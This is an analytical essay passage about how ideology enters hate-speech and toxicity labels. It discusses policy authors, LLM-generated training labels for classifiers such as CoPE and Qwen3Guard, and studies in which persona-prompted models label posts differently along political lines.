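Suppose one team writes a rule against demeaning generalisations about immigrants, and gives "They should learn the language before they ask for anything" as an example of a violation. Ruth and Daniel both follow the rule and flag the comment. Another team's rule lists the same comment as a permitted opinion about policy, and under that rule they both leave it unflagged. Ruth and Daniel agree with each other both times, but the two rules lead to opposite labels.

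The test model shows where the ideology has gone. If everyone applies the reading of the rule's author, a, the author's strictness and ideology replace the annotator's, and the rating becomes

y_ij = p_j + s_a + β·b_a·c_j + e_ij

The policy author's ideology, b_a, is the same for every annotator. A researcher who compares annotators will find that ideology has no effect, because the author's contribution looks like part of the post's average harm. High agreement shows that annotators applied the rule consistently, but not whether b_a is zero.

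It could be close to zero. A committee of people with opposing politics might write a rule nearer the political middle than most individual annotators are. Röttger and colleagues also point out that a written rule makes the chosen belief visible, so people can review it and object. They can't do that with the majority vote of three anonymous crowdworkers.

### One comment under two policies

Language models now apply many of these rules. CoPE, a safety classifier from the American company Zentropi, reads a policy and a text, and returns 1 if the text violates the policy and 0 if it does not. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, explain how they made the training labels for the first version:

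1. The team writes a policy with a definition, a list of what it covers, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the policy in different words with the same meaning.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a set of texts under both versions.
4. The team sets aside every text that got the same label twice. For the others, they choose the label that is more faithful to the original policy.
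5. They clarify the policy and repeat the process until the two sets of labels match closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.
6. People make final corrections, again by looking at texts whose labels differed between versions of the policy.

The developers give two hate speech policies as examples of the range they wanted. A narrow one prohibits only violent threats against a few groups, while a broad one prohibits microaggressions (everyday slights) against many. The comment about learning the language contains no threat, so it gets a 0 under the narrow policy, and Ruth and Daniel would agree on that label.

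Under the broad policy, somebody has to decide whether the comment is a slight and against whom, since its writer names nobody. If GPT-4 labels it a microaggression against immigrants under both wordings, the comment enters the training data with a 1, without anyone on the team having to read it. If GPT-4 labels it that way under only one wording, a team member decides. The team might then add a line to the policy about comments that tell a group to earn its help, for use on similar cases in later rounds.

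The same comment can therefore be labeled 1 under the broad policy and 0 under the narrow one in the training data. Chakrabarti and colleagues created such conflicts deliberately by writing a moderate policy and four stricter or more lenient versions for each area of harm. In some areas they also made smaller changes, such as removing a protected group. A model can't predict these conflicting labels from a general idea of what is hateful, so it has to follow the policy it is given.

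This answers part of CDA's criticism well, because the classifier is not permanently tied to one group's standard, and the businesses and communities that use it can write their own. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, praises the current version because teams "stay in charge of what counts as harmful on their platform". The operator's beliefs then replace the annotators', but the operator states them openly in the policy.

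The language model's reading of the policy is harder to inspect. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one on which independent human readers reach at least 0.9 agreement, but their procedure measures how well GPT-4's labels agree when the wording changes. GPT-4 applies the same assumptions to both versions, so if it reads "they" as immigrants, or treats a demand to learn the language as harmless, the labels will match and the team will set the text aside. Two readings by one model are far from independent, and the jury theorem's case for majority voting depends on independence.

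The developers also avoided criteria that require subjective interpretation, such as inferring what a writer intended. That makes policies clearer, but much of Ruth and Daniel's disagreement is about what the comment's writer implies. A policy can avoid that question only by excluding such comments or by fixing an answer in advance.

Policy writing is also becoming partly automated. *AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, a Tech Policy Press article by one of CoPE's developers, identifies drafting clear policies as the new bottleneck and suggests that AI can help with that too.

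### How closely models follow the policy

Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for the current version, describes a similar process in which the team wrote the policies and a language model helped relabel the texts in four passes. On policies and texts that were not in its training data, the classifier had an F1 of 0.87 for hate speech, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5.4.

CoPE's developers define toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. In the toxicity test, GPT-5.4 flagged every text labelled as a violation, but only 41% of the texts it flagged had that label. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 97% of the labelled violations, and 46% of the texts it flagged had the label. In the hate speech test, the label applied to 88% of the texts that GPT-5.4 flagged. The general-purpose models may have used a broader idea of toxicity instead of the narrow definition, much as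 the control group of annotators relied on their own views.

CoPE did better. It caught 85% of violations, and 76% of its flags were correct. This could mean that contradictory training makes a model follow unusual definitions more faithfully. But CoPE's training labels were made in the same way as the test labels, so it may also have learned how the team and its labelling models resolve unclear cases. Labels from people outside the project would help separate the two explanations.

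Other developers use language models to deal with disputed labels. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that its training data excludes texts whose existing label differed from a language model's. The stated purpose is to remove mistakes, which many public datasets contain. However, this filter would also remove a text that people had labelled correctly by their own standards if the model's label reflected different standards.

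Alibaba's Qwen team wrote a labelling policy that includes a category for "politically sensitive topics", and labelled texts under it by a vote among several Qwen models (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The team then trained a stricter and a looser model, and kept texts on which the two models disagreed under the label "controversial". An operator can choose whether to block these texts.

That is more flexible than a single verdict, but it captures only differences in strictness, and Ruth and Daniel are equally strict on average. If both Qwen models classified the comment about learning the language as clearly safe, it would not count as controversial, however much people argued over it.

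### Models given the backgrounds of human annotators

Even if language models label consistently, telling them to label as particular people should show whether they can reproduce the differences between human annotators. Giorgi and colleagues gave Solar, a small open model, a definition of hate speech and the characteristics of each person who had labelled posts in their hate speech data, including age, race, religion, income and political ideology. Solar then labelled the same posts in that person's role.

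The researchers examined 1,950 combinations of an annotator characteristic and a target, such as Christian annotators and posts about bisexual people. Human annotators with the characteristic labelled differently from those without it in 900 combinations (46%). The model did so in 65 (3%).

The human figure may be inflated. Posts had 3.5 labels on average with a standard deviation of 27, so at least one post must have had more than 200. The researchers compared every relevant pair of labels on a post, so a few heavily labelled posts could account for most of the comparisons. The model labelled those posts too, so this doesn't explain why it produced so many fewer differences.

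Only 36 combinations showed a significant difference for both people and the model. Across these, the direction and strength of the human differences were unrelated to the model's (a correlation of −0.105). With 36 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.42 to 0.23, so a close match is very unlikely. They did match in one case, where men saw more hate towards gay people than other annotators did, and so did the model when it labelled as a man.

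The result and the high agreement among language models on election posts both support the idea that models reduce variation between annotators. The result also suggests that a model's remaining biases are not simply copies of human ones. For example, Solar labelled much less content as hateful towards bisexual people when it was labelling as a Christian. But Solar and the three other models that Giorgi and colleagues tested were small and are now old, and newer models may imitate people better.

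### Models given political personas

Political differences become much larger when researchers choose extreme personas and texts about politics. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme answers and had the model label texts or memes as those personas.

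The personas hardly affected accuracy on 10,000 ordinary examples. Llama 3.1 70B was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. But it flagged 36.7% of texts when given a left-wing libertarian persona and 31.5% when given a right-wing authoritarian one, a difference that a developer would have missed by checking only accuracy.

The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows how often left- and right-wing personas flagged attacks on Democrats and Republicans. Its last two columns are calculated from the published odds ratios. General strictness is the left-wing personas' odds of flagging a post divided by the right-wing personas' odds, averaged over the two targets. The own-side effect is the factor by which the odds ratio rose for attacks on Democrats and fell for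 attacks on Republicans, so 1 means the target made no difference.

| Model | Attacks on Democrats flagged (left, right) | Attacks on Republicans flagged (left, right) | General strictness | Own-side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55%, 42% | 51%, 41% | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50%, 44% | 45%, 51% | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65%, 49% | 56%, 68% | 1.07 | 1.81 |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas were stricter about attacks on both parties. In the two larger models, left-wing and right-wing personas were each stricter about attacks on their own side, which matches the direction prediction for people. The pattern also held for posts about liberals, conservatives and other political groups. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, but they tested only three text models, one of them from a different family.

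Personas with similar politics also agreed more with each other. For Llama 3.1 70B, average kappa on the political posts was 0.58 between personas from the same quarter of the political map and 0.41 between those from different quarters. The difference was 0.90 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.63 on the ordinary texts.

The experiment shows that a model can produce opposing ideological readings of the same post, and that a short persona description is enough to change which reading it produces. It doesn't show that a model without a persona favours one side. The personas' answers also shouldn't be treated as evidence about human readers, because the model may be reproducing what its training text contains about partisans, and the researchers chose personas whose answers were already extreme.

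### Separating removal from relocation

A detailed policy might suppress this effect in models, as detailed guidelines suppressed disagreement among people. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier study of memes by the same group, used a prompt that asked whether a meme was harmful but did not define harm. Researchers could give the same personas a short definition, a detailed policy or no policy, and measure the own-side effect each time. If the effect fell to 1 under the detailed policy, the policy would have removed the variation that the personas introduced.

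To run the equivalent experiment with people, researchers would need to measure the annotators' beliefs and have them label posts that attack each political side. If β falls to zero under detailed guidelines, the annotators' ideology no longer affects their labels. It would be useful to report the result separately for posts that the guidelines don't clearly cover, since annotators have to use their own judgement on those.

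Neither experiment would show whether the ideology had moved to the policy's author, because everyone would be applying the same policy. To find out, researchers could ask, say, 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing people to write policies from the same brief, then have the same annotators or models apply all 40 to the same posts. If the labels did not depend on the authors' politics, writing precise rules would have removed the ideology. If left-wing authors' policies caught more attacks on the left and right-wing authors' policies caught more attacks on the right, the ideology would have moved to the authors. Applying one policy to a million texts gives very precise information about those texts, but still samples only one author or team.

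Researchers could isolate the effect of the model's training by keeping the policy fixed. They could use a policy that protects all political or religious groups equally, swap the group named in each post, and see whether the label changes. They would need to choose posts that keep their meaning after the swap, since a stereotype about one group may make no sense about another. Repeating the test with models from different developers would show whether the models share leanings. Zentropi had not finished a comprehensive evaluation of CoPE for bias when it last updated the documentation in May 2026, and it advises users to monitor how the classifier treats different demographic groups.
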